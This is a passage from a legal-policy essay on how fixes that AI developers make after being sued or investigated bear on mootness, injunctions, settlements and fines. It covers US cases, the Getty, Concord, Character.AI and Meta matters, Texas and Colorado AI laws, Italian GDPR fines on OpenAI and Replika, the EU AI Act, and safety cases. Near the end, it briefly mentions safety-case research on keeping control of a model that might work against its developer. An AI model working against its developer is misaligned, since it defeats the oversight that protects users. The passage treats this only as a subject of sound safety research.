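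The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953). An investment banker named Hancock sat on the boards of three pairs of companies that the government considered competitors. Soon after the government sued, Hancock resigned from one board in each pair, and the defendants said under oath that they did not intend to revive the arrangement. The Court separated two questions that are easy to confuse:

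- Is the case still alive? The defendant has to show that there is no reasonable expectation that the wrong will be repeated. This burden is heavy, and a promise to behave does not meet it.
- Should the judge issue an order? Here the plaintiff has to show a "cognizable danger of recurrent violation", which means more than a bare possibility. The judge considers whether the defendant sincerely intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped, and sometimes what kind of violation it committed.

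The Supreme Court held that the government's case was not moot, but that the trial judge had acted reasonably in refusing an order. The government pointed out that Hancock had kept the seats despite five years of official attempts at persuasion and had never conceded that they were illegal. The Court answered that the government's delay in suing suggested that it had doubts too.

Justice William Douglas dissented. Hancock's bank traditionally asked for a board seat when it raised money for a company, so Douglas thought the judge should have examined the bank's habits as well as one partner's resignation. Similarly, how an AI developer usually decides between safety and a product launch is better evidence of its future conduct than one restored guardrail.

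In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had discharged more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed. Laidlaw came into substantial compliance after environmental groups sued, and it later closed the plant, dismantled it and put it up for sale. The Court still would not treat the case as moot unless it was "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. Laidlaw had kept its permit, and the Court left the lower courts to decide whether the case met that standard.

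Under *Laidlaw*, it also matters whether the plaintiff sues before or after the fix. A plaintiff who sues first can make the defendant prove that the conduct won't return, while one who sues after the conduct has stopped must show a real threat of future harm before a federal court will consider an order. Suppose two families want a federal judge to order a chatbot developer to provide parental alerts, and the developer introduces them in September. The family that sued in August keeps its claim for an order unless the developer can prove that it won't remove the alerts, but the family that sues in October may have no such claim.

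A later fix does not end a claim for money. The trial judge had imposed a civil penalty of $405,800 on Laidlaw, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that the company would still owe it even if it had gone out of business. Stevens compared civil penalties to punitive damages and noted that nobody thought a defendant could make a punitive damages claim moot by behaving better after the complaint.

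In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the FBI had put him on the No Fly List partly because of his religion and had offered to help take him off if he informed on members of his mosque. The government removed him in 2016, after he sued, and an official declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court found that this was not enough to end the case. The declaration covered what Fikre had already done, but it did not rule out relisting him if he attended the same mosque again or refused another request to inform. The years he had spent off the list were not enough either. The Court said that a defendant need not admit it was wrong, but must prove what it will do in the future.

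A defendant can meet this burden. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike had sued a small company over a shoe design, and the company had asked the court to cancel Nike's trademark. Nike then promised unconditionally and irrevocably never to sue over the company's existing designs or close imitations of them. The Supreme Court held that this ended the dispute, because it could not imagine a shoe the company might plausibly make that the promise did not cover.

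These decisions bind federal courts, while most of the families suing OpenAI are in California state courts. A California judge does not have to apply the federal test for mootness, but the state's courts also generally refuse an injunction when the conduct is unlikely to happen again.

### A guardrail that the developer can switch off

Laidlaw would have had to rebuild a plant to resume its violations, but an engineer can disable a filter by changing one setting, and users may not notice for weeks. This table applies the federal test to some steps a developer might take after a lawsuit.

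| What the developer does | How it could go back | Likely effect on the claim for an order |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on a filter | Change a setting | Not moot |
| Turns on a filter and swears that it has no current plans to remove it | Change its plans, then the setting | Not moot, as in *Fikre* |
| Withdraws the model | Release another model with the same weakness | Probably not moot |
| Makes an irrevocable promise that covers future models | Break the promise and face a new suit | Possibly moot, as in *Already* |

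A developer whose promises are too limited to end the case against it may still avoid a court order, as Hancock did. It could argue that removing a suicide filter after a public lawsuit would be commercially disastrous, which is a good argument while the lawsuit is in the news. The Raines could respond that OpenAI had already revised its rules on self-harm twice. If they can prove that those revisions weakened the safeguards, they would show a real danger that OpenAI will weaken them again.

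A guardrail can also stop working without anyone deciding to remove it. If engineers tune a filter to the way one model writes, it may miss the same content when a new model phrases it differently. The developer could then keep a promise to retain the filter even though it gave almost no protection. Any promise or order needs to specify what the guardrail must achieve and to cover later models.

But a judge can't just order a developer to make its chatbot safe. A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do, so that the company knows when it would be in contempt. If the order names a particular filter, it may soon force the company to keep using an outdated one. The Supreme Court accepted in *Laidlaw* that an injunction can be too intrusive when it requires a court to supervise a company continuously, and a chatbot that changes every two weeks would need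 unusually close supervision. These problems are a good reason to negotiate the order's wording with the people who run the system.

### Getty, Concord and Character.AI

Guardrails have already changed what plaintiffs ask for in AI disputes. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It claimed, among other things, that certain prompts produced images that copied its photographs. Stability blocked those prompts after the case had begun, and Getty then dropped the claim, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Getty had in effect obtained the remedy it wanted.

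As a result, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did not rule on whether those images infringed copyright in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (High Court of Justice, 2025). Getty also got less than a court order would have given it. Blocking particular prompts may not stop a differently worded prompt from producing the same picture, and it has no effect on downloaded copies of the model.

The block did not end Stability's liability for its past conduct, though. Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment* explains that Smith still found a limited infringement of Getty's trademarks, because a few images from early versions of Stable Diffusion had features resembling Getty's watermarks.

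Concord and other music publishers got a firmer commitment from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. They sued in October 2023, alleging among other things that Claude reproduced song lyrics, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that required Anthropic to maintain its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. Anthropic could change the guardrails but not make them materially less effective. If the publishers reported a failure, Anthropic had to investigate and respond in writing.

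The agreement settled only part of the request, since a filter on what Claude writes did not address the publishers' complaint that Anthropic had trained it on their lyrics. The publishers also wanted the court to stop Anthropic from training models on the lyrics, but in March 2025 Lee refused, partly because they had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without an order.

The wording of the Concord agreement would suit many chatbot cases because it allows filters to change and covers models that did not exist when the parties signed. Its weak point is the phrase "materially less effective", because the two sides could disagree about how to measure effectiveness.

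Character.AI, a company whose users chat with fictional characters, made the largest change of the three. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company announced new safety features the week she sued and later added a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and it did so the following month.

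Barring minors from a product's main feature is expensive, which makes it better evidence of lasting change than another pop-up warning. But other families had sued by then and legislators were considering bans, so it is hard to tell how much of the change resulted from Garcia's case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI now has a duty to keep minors out of open-ended chats or only a policy it could reverse.

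### Who pays the lawyers when a fix ends the case

A plaintiff who gets a fix without a court order may also have to pay their own legal costs. Under many American laws, a plaintiff can recover attorneys' fees only as the "prevailing party". *Laidlaw* did not decide whether this includes someone whose lawsuit merely prompted the defendant to change. A year later, in *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that it does not, because the change has to come from a judgment or a settlement backed by a court's authority.

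California's highest court decided otherwise in *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004). The carmaker had advertised a truck as able to tow far more than it safely could, and it offered to buy the trucks back soon after customers sued. The court held that plaintiffs in a public-interest case can recover fees if their suit had merit and caused the defendant to change its conduct, and if they had first tried to settle. A family whose lawsuit led a chatbot developer to protect all its young users might therefore recover fees under California law that it could not get under most federal laws. The developer could avoid paying them by showing that it had already planned the change, so its internal schedules would matter here as well.

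The federal rule gives the plaintiff's lawyers a financial reason to insist on a court-approved agreement. This often serves the public too, because such an agreement is harder to abandon.

### How a settlement makes a fix enforceable

Meta's settlement with the states is the largest example so far. The trial began on August 18, 2026, according to the California Attorney General, but Meta settled a week later, so the jury never weighed the policy changes that the states had tried to exclude. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

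Teenagers will generally be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps will be closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta (2026) adds in its announcement that teenagers cannot turn off the daily limits, that the apps will mute notifications during school hours, and that parents will get new controls. The company says these changes build on its "longstanding efforts". It admits no wrongdoing, which fits the reasoning in *Fikre*, where the justices cared about future conduct and did not require an apology.

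These limits are enforceable because they are part of a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge issues as a court order. If Meta had adopted them on its own, it could have dropped them a year later. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the court has entered the judgment, which set Meta's deadlines running. If Meta now lifted the two-hour limit without permission, the states could ask the judge to enforce the order or hold the company in contempt, without having to prove again that Instagram harms anyone. To loosen such an order, a company normally has to persuade the judge that circumstances have changed significantly, unless the agreement provides another way.

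A purely private settlement gives less protection. If the company breaks it, the other side usually has to bring a new suit for breach of contract, and a third person harmed by the breach may have no right to enforce the settlement.

Competition makes a binding duty more valuable. Meta argues that its limits will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open another app, so Meta has a commercial reason to relax the limit if its rivals don't adopt one. A chatbot developer would have the same reason to relax its guardrails if they sent teenagers to a less careful competitor.

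The order still needs someone to check it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, notes in *Litigating Technology Design* that important decisions about how to carry out and evaluate Meta's protections are still to come. It recommends independent oversight of whether the settlement measurably reduces risks to young people, which is a more demanding standard than whether Meta has installed the features. As with Tesla's recall, a company can finish installing a remedy that doesn't work. For example, Meta could enforce a two-hour limit on every account it knows belongs to a teenager while many teenagers use accounts that give a false age.

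*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance for settlements and orders of this kind, including ones that involve chatbots. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the framework draws on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies and aims to match each remedy to a specific harm. Several of the authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in strong remedies. Their emphasis on enforcement is still sound, because a general promise to protect children is very hard for a judge to enforce.

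The parties in a chatbot case could borrow from both Concord and Meta. The developer would promise to detect conversations about suicide at least as well as it does on the day it signs, and to meet that standard with every new model before releasing it. An outside expert would run agreed tests at fixed intervals and report failures to the plaintiffs and the judge. The developer could replace any filter without asking permission if the new one did at least as well on the tests.

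OpenAI may soon have to consider terms like these. Bernard and Hendrix observe that many of the claims in the eight state suits of October 2026 resemble those Meta had just settled. Some terms would be easy for OpenAI to accept, since it already has parental controls and would only be promising to keep them. The states would still gain something, because OpenAI could no longer remove the controls whenever it liked.

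## Later fixes and the size of regulatory penalties

The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties as well as safeguards. Lawmakers let a later fix affect a penalty in three ways. A cure period cancels the penalty if the company fixes the violation by the deadline. A defense protects a company that discovered the violation itself, for example by testing its own system. A mitigating factor only lowers the fine. Texas's AI law has both a cure period and a defense, while European authorities mostly rely on mitigating factors.

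### The cure period in Texas

Texas's AI law, usually called HB 149 after the bill that created it, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans a short list of practices, and most of the bans depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide. Injured people can't sue under the law, so enforcement is mainly up to the state's attorney general. The procedure in Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has three steps:

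1. The attorney general determines that a company has violated the law and notifies it in writing, naming the provisions.
2. The attorney general waits 60 days before suing.
3. If the company cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement, the attorney general can't sue over it.

The company must state that it has cured the violation, supplied documents showing how, and changed its internal policies as needed to prevent another. It doesn't have to let anyone test the fix.

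It doesn't have to tell the people affected either. Texas's privacy law is stricter. To use the 30-day cure period in Texas Public Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154*, a company must also state that it has told the consumer, if it has their contact details. AI developers would probably resist a similar duty, because Texas's evidence rules let a jury see a manufacturer's written notice telling a buyer that a product is defective.

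A company that doesn't cure in time faces these penalties:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Breach of the written statement | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

HB 149 doesn't define "cure" or say which violations are curable, and a court decides these questions only if the attorney general sues. A clinic that forgot to tell patients they were dealing with an AI system can clearly cure the violation by adding the notice. A developer that designed a chatbot to encourage suicide can redesign it, but the redesign does nothing for a user who has died. A judge might well call that violation uncurable, which would make the penalty roughly 7 to 20 times as large. Even for an uncurable violation, the attorney general would have to give notice and wait 60 days before suing.

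The penalty for breaching the written statement looks too low. A company that tells the attorney general it has solved a problem, and then lets the problem return, owes the same amount as one that never fixed it. The daily penalty is a better deterrent, since 30 days at the top rate comes to $1.2 million. The law also doesn't say how to count violations. If a court counted each affected user as a violation, the $10,000 minimum would come to $10 million for 1,000 users.

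The cure period covers only violations of HB 149. Law360 describes Texas's October 2026 suit against OpenAI as a consumer-protection case, so the cure period may not help the company there.

### Flaws the company found itself

HB 149 also stops a court from holding a company liable if the company discovered the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a business using the system, or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
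- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

The wording doesn't require the company to fix anything. Read literally, it lets a developer find a flaw by testing in January, leave it unfixed, and still escape liability in December. The developer wouldn't have to report the flaw either, whereas US environmental and criminal enforcers generally reward companies for disclosing violations. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, and the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill would help justify one because it lists public safety among the law's aims.

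"Feedback" is also very broad. A complaint from a user's parents would seem to count, and so might the attorney general's notice, though the legislature can't have meant to include that. The defense fits poorly with bans that depend on intent, since a company that meant to encourage self-harm would hardly need a test to discover that its system does so. It makes more sense for a large company whose managers learn from a test what one of its teams has built.

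The attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system the company has not yet deployed. This simpler provision may do more to encourage early fixes, because a developer risks no penalty under this law by looking hard for flaws before release.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a more careful version of the defense. It required a company to both discover and cure the violation, and to otherwise comply with a recognized risk framework. But Colorado repealed the law before its effective date of June 30, 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

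Colorado's new law removes the defense, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, though the firm considers this less significant than it appears. The law also drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems, so companies have less to defend themselves against. The remaining duties are mostly to keep records and to tell consumers when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them.

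Colorado has kept a cure period, but a narrower one than Texas's. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a curable violation unless it is "known or repeated", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. After that, the penalty can reach $20,000 per violation. The exception for known violations could discourage testing, because a company that tests its system and finds a violation may lose the cure period if it is slow to act, while a company that never tested keeps it. This problem mostly disappears if courts take "known" to mean that the company knew it was breaking the law and carried on.

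Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so for now the credit a company gets for correcting a violation can depend on which state's law it broke.

### Credit for fixes under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no cure period. Article 83(2) instead gives national authorities 11 factors to consider when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. A later fix can affect several of them:

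- how long the violation lasted and how many people it affected
- what the company did to reduce the damage to those people
- how far it cooperated with the authority to put things right
- how the authority found out, and in particular whether the company told it
- whether the company obeyed earlier orders on the same subject.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, adopted guidelines in May 2023 on how to use these factors. An authority first sets a starting amount based on the type of violation, its seriousness and the company's revenue. For a highly serious violation, the starting amount is normally between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The authority then adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors, and checks that the result is within the maximum and is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

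Under the guidelines, steps to reduce the damage are more likely to earn credit if the company takes them on its own initiative before it learns of the authority's investigation. This cutoff is earlier than in Texas, where the 60 days don't begin until the attorney general has found a violation. A company gets no credit for ordinary cooperation, which the law requires, and it normally gets none for a violation that the authority discovered through a complaint.

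### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied these guidelines to OpenAI. The Garante had blocked ChatGPT in Italy on March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach. On April 11 it agreed to lift the block if OpenAI made several changes, and the service returned that month. The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024.

In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, the authority listed four kinds of later change as mitigating:

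- fuller privacy notices, including on the use of personal data to train models
- a more prominent place for those notices, so that people could read them before signing up
- an age gate for new and existing users
- limits on the use of personal data during training.

OpenAI made these changes after the block, and the April order had required several of them. The Garante thus treated them more generously than the guidelines suggest for measures a company takes once it knows of an investigation. It credited them under the cooperation factor, as efforts to remedy the violation, while the guidelines' advice on timing comes under the damage factor.

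The Garante was stricter about duration. OpenAI's violations had lasted only four months, which would ordinarily count in its favor, but the Garante gave this little weight because its own emergency order had ended them. That seems right, because otherwise a regulator that acted quickly would reduce the fine it could later impose.

OpenAI's quick repair helped it more with the data breach. The Garante considered the company's failure to notify it of the breach a minor violation, partly because OpenAI had suspended the service, fixed the bug and helped fix the open-source software it came from. The breach had also potentially affected only 440 users in Italy. The Garante fined OpenAI €320,000 for the failure to notify, compared with €9 million for its failures on legal grounds for training, privacy notices and age checks.

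The other €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for OpenAI's failure to properly carry out a remedy ordered after the original violations. The April order required a public information campaign in the Italian media, and the Garante found that the company had failed to deliver it. The Garante rejected OpenAI's explanation that it had been a small organization with little time.

On the question of fault, OpenAI said that it had never planned to run a large consumer service and that it had quickly improved its practices once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante replied that waiting for success before complying with the law was negligent. It then counted the improvements in OpenAI's favor when it set the fine. A regulator can probably keep judging fault separate from setting a penalty more easily than a jury could.

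The decision gives no starting amounts or percentages, so it's impossible to tell how much the fixes reduced the penalties. The legal maximum for the gravest violations was 4% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023, or about €37.9 million, so under the guidelines the starting amount for a highly serious violation would have been at least €7.6 million. The €9 million penalty is only a little above that, which might mean a large discount from a high starting amount or a small discount from a low one. The €5.68 million penalty is below it, even though the authority rated that violation as highly serious and none of the four credited changes related to the campaign. A developer reading the decision would learn that fixes can reduce a penalty, but not whether an earlier fix would save it €100,000 or €5 million.

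### What the Rome court decided

OpenAI challenged the fine, and on March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled it. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante no longer had the power to impose it and that the case should have moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings and almost nine months before it decided them.

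The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by February 2024 and should pass on only those that were continuing. It had sent Ireland the part of the file on a complaint about false statements ChatGPT made about people, because it took OpenAI's ongoing work on its models' accuracy as a sign that the violation had not ended.

Under this distinction, Italy would, oddly, have kept the power to fine OpenAI for violations the company had fixed, while those it had not fixed would have gone to another regulator. Colla rejected the distinction for other reasons, mainly that it had no basis in the law and would force a court to classify the violation before deciding who had the power to judge it.

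OpenAI avoided the €15 million fine because it had created an Irish subsidiary, which did nothing to make ChatGPT safer. It had also objected to the size of the fine, but the court did not need to rule on that. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga's observation that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The Garante's treatment of later fixes therefore shows how one regulator thinks, but no court has approved or rejected it.

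### Replika

The Garante's other major chatbot case concerned Replika, an app that lets users create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, the authority ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Replika was supposed to be for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it had no way to block users who made clear that they were children. Luka blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to let the app return if Luka met six conditions, and in July Luka reported that it had met them.

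The authority issued its final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), almost two years later. It judged the violations as they stood on February 2, 2023, so nothing Luka did afterwards could undo them. It then checked what Luka had changed since that date to decide whether it still needed to order anything.

| Luka's later change | What the Garante found in April 2025 | Further order? |
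|---|---|---|
| Stated its legal grounds for each use of personal data | Violation remedied | No |
| Rewrote its privacy policy | Still only in English, silent on how long Luka kept data, and potentially misleading about transfers to the US | Yes |
| Added an age gate and a 24-hour wait after a failed attempt | Easy to get around | Yes |
| Let users flag unsuitable replies | A welcome step, but with no visible effect | No |

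The age gate had several weaknesses. Luka had told the Garante that it would enforce the 24-hour wait partly with a cookie, a file stored in the user's browser. Someone browsing in private mode could fail the age check and then register with another email address, even a made-up one. A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could later change it to the real one and keep using the app. Luka had also promised to analyze users' language for signs that they were under 18, but the app asked for confirmation only when a user clearly said they were.

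The decision treats fault and the need for an order as separate questions, much as American courts try to do, and gives the fixes full weight only on the need for an order. The fine was €5 million, according to Garante Privacy's press release *AI* (2025). The fixes' effect on that amount is unknown because the authority removed its reasoning about the fine from the published decision while Luka's appeal was pending. 2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025) lists several aggravating circumstances and no credit for later changes, but a consultancy's summary is weak evidence of how the Garante set the fine.

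Luka told the authority in 2023 that its only EU base was in the Netherlands. If it repeats that argument, its appeal against this fine could also be decided on which country's regulator had the power to impose it.

### The AI Act's two lists

The EU's AI Act treats fixes differently depending on whether the violation concerns an AI system, such as a hiring tool, or a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude.

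Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets fines for most violations involving AI systems. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations. The higher figure applies to large companies. National authorities should consider factors much like those in the GDPR, including what the company did to reduce the harm, how far it cooperated to remedy the violation, and whether it reported the violation itself.

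Article 101 covers fines that the European Commission imposes on providers of general-purpose models, including any that result from its inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The list of factors for setting the fine is much shorter. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. It must also take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice or during talks with the Commission. Article 101 does not mention reducing harm, cooperating or self-reporting.

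A later fix can reduce a fine under Article 101 because it shortens the violation, and the Commission could hardly call a fine proportionate if it ignored a complete repair. But a provider that offers its new guardrail as a formal commitment has a stronger claim to credit than one that just adds it. That seems reasonable, because the Commission can make the commitment binding. The article doesn't guarantee that a commitment will reduce the fine, though, and a provider that made one and broke it might pay more.

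Omitting self-reporting is harder to justify. The Commission knows less about a frontier model than its developer does, so it needs voluntary reports more than an authority that inspects hiring tools does. It could take such reports into account when it judges what penalty is proportionate, but a developer deciding whether to come forward would prefer to see that in writing.

### One violation fixed at three different times

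Suppose a developer launches a companion chatbot on January 1 without an age check that the law requires. A parent complains to the developer on March 1. On May 1 the regulator tells the developer it is investigating, and on July 1 it sends a formal notice of violation. The regulator uses a starting amount of €10 million for the fine. The amounts and percentages in this table are invented, because neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a discount for a fix.

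| Date of the fix | Length of the violation | Invented discount | Fine with a mitigating factor | Fine with a 60-day cure period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1, before any complaint | 1 month | 50% | €5 million | None |
| April 1, after the complaint but before the inquiry | 3 months | 25% | €7.5 million | None |
| August 1, after formal notice | 7 months | 10% | €9 million | None |

With a cure period, the date of the fix doesn't affect the penalty as long as the company meets the deadline. Suppose the age check would cost the developer €100,000 a month in lost subscriptions. By waiting from February to August, the developer keeps €600,000, and if it is confident it can fix the problem within 60 days of a notice, it risks no penalty from this regulator.

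With the invented discounts, the same delay adds €4 million to the fine. If the chance of being fined is the same either way, waiting saves money only when that chance is below 15%. Waiting would be even worse in practice, because a longer violation would probably raise the starting amount, and a regulator is less likely to pursue a problem that lasted only a month. Still, few regulators have the staff to examine every chatbot, so a developer might reasonably put its chance of a fine well below 15%, in which case the discounts would do little to encourage an early fix.

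The guidelines would support treating the April and August fixes somewhat differently, because the company learned of the investigation between the two. They don't treat the parent's complaint as a cutoff. A regulator could still give the February fix more credit, since the company found the problem without help and exposed fewer children to it.

Under HB 149's defense, the developer could escape liability in the case of the February fix if it had discovered the missing age check by testing, and in the case of the April fix because the parent's complaint would count as feedback. Read literally, the defense could apply even if the developer had never added the check.

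### The argument over cure periods

Supporters of cure periods emphasize speed. The Garante fined OpenAI 19 months after blocking ChatGPT, and the court case took well over another year and ended with no fine. A company can fix a problem within 60 days of a cure notice, with hardly any lawyers involved. California's privacy law once had a 30-day cure period, and in July 2021 the state's attorney general reported that 75% of notified companies had acted to comply within that time. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation.

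That is a good record, but many of the violations were easy to correct, such as a missing link or an incomplete privacy policy. The record also doesn't show that companies would have moved more slowly if they had still faced a fine. OpenAI made enough changes to get ChatGPT back online in Italy within a month, without any promise that the Garante would waive the penalty. But a ban is a much harsher threat than a fine, and regulators can't impose one for every missing notice.

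Small companies have a stronger claim to time to fix a violation before they are penalized. A three-person team building a companion app on another company's model may not know that Texas has an AI law, and one uncurable violation could cost them $200,000. But HB 149 gives the same 60-day cure period to OpenAI, which can afford to find out what the law requires. Legislators could limit cure periods to small companies or scale the penalties, as Article 99 of the AI Act does by applying the lower of its two maximum fines to small companies.

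Cure periods also seem fair when a law is new and nobody is sure what it means. Colorado's new law depends on whether an automated system "materially influences" a decision, and companies will disagree in good faith about what that covers. But a dispute that ends in a cure never reaches a judge, so the meaning can stay unclear for years. Setting an expiry date for the cure period would help, as would publishing guidance based on the notices that the attorney general sends. California ended companies' automatic right to cure privacy violations in 2023, and the cure period in Colorado's privacy law expired in 2025.

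The main objection to a cure period is that it lets a company avoid a penalty for its first violation. The company can ignore the law until it receives a notice, then comply and keep whatever it earned in the meantime. A 60-day cure period puts almost no pressure on a chatbot developer that can add a filter in an afternoon.

A company can't count on a cure period to spare it the consequences of a violation. Users can still sue under other laws, a court may find the violation uncurable, and Colorado denies the cure period to companies whose violations are known or repeated. These risks are real for a developer whose chatbot has hurt someone, but they are much smaller when the harm is hard to see, as when thousands of children have used an app meant for adults and no family has yet linked it to any harm.

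The objection is strongest where the violation endangers people, and fairly weak where a company has left out a notice that it can add later without lasting harm to anyone. A cure period suits most of what Colorado's new law requires, but not HB 149's ban on systems that aim to encourage suicide. There, a penalty discount that shrinks with every week of delay would give the developer a reason to fix the system before the attorney general sends a notice of violation.

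## Safety cases as a dated record of what the developer knew

A penalty discount that shrinks with every week of delay works only if the regulator can find out when the developer learned of the danger. A jury deciding on punitive damages needs the same date, and both usually have to piece it together from emails and test logs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it could make the date easier to establish. If a developer writes one before releasing a chatbot and dates every revision, a court can read what the developer believed on the day someone was hurt.

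### The parts of a safety case

Engineers lay out safety cases in different ways, but a good one has five parts:

- a claim about what is safe, for which use and under which conditions
- an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim
- evidence, such as test results, design records and reports of past incidents
- assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving them
- known doubts, meaning weaknesses that the writers have noticed and not resolved.

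One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a real example. It claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, because the model could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, since the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. A reader who thinks 16 people are too few can see how much of the argument depends on them.

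Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. The regulator sets a goal, and each company has to argue that its equipment meets it. This approach suits AI, where a detailed technical rule might be out of date within months. The drawback is that the company seeking approval also writes the argument.

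### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, recounts in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. He found that the aircraft's safety case, completed only a year or so earlier, had missed the danger.

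The 2009 Nimrod Review called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as form-filling. Consultants' fees were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave (2017) later described the result as "paper safety" and complained of bureaucratic length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues report that the review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

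Critics have also suggested that companies like safety cases for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that compliance was neither cheap nor easy. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies wanted to save money, but the Nimrod's owners paid a great deal for a safety case that was nearly worthless.

A court should not accept a safety case as proof that a developer was careful. A bad safety case can still be useful evidence, because it shows what the developer failed to examine. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, shows that its writers missed the risk of fire.

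### Safety cases for AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases part of its research in 2024. It expected them to combine several kinds of evidence, including red teams' failed attempts to break the safeguards and information about how the company is run. AISI thought it was too early to write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2024, so it planned partial "sketches" instead. Its researchers have since written one to show that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and another about keeping control of a model that might work against its developer.

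Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think much of this work starts too late. Its usual argument is that a model is safe because nobody found a serious problem just before release. Aircraft engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout the design, and use tests as a further check. The difference would matter in *Raine*, where the family's main allegation about safeguards concerns revisions to OpenAI's training guidelines. A safety case that covered only the final tests might omit those revisions.

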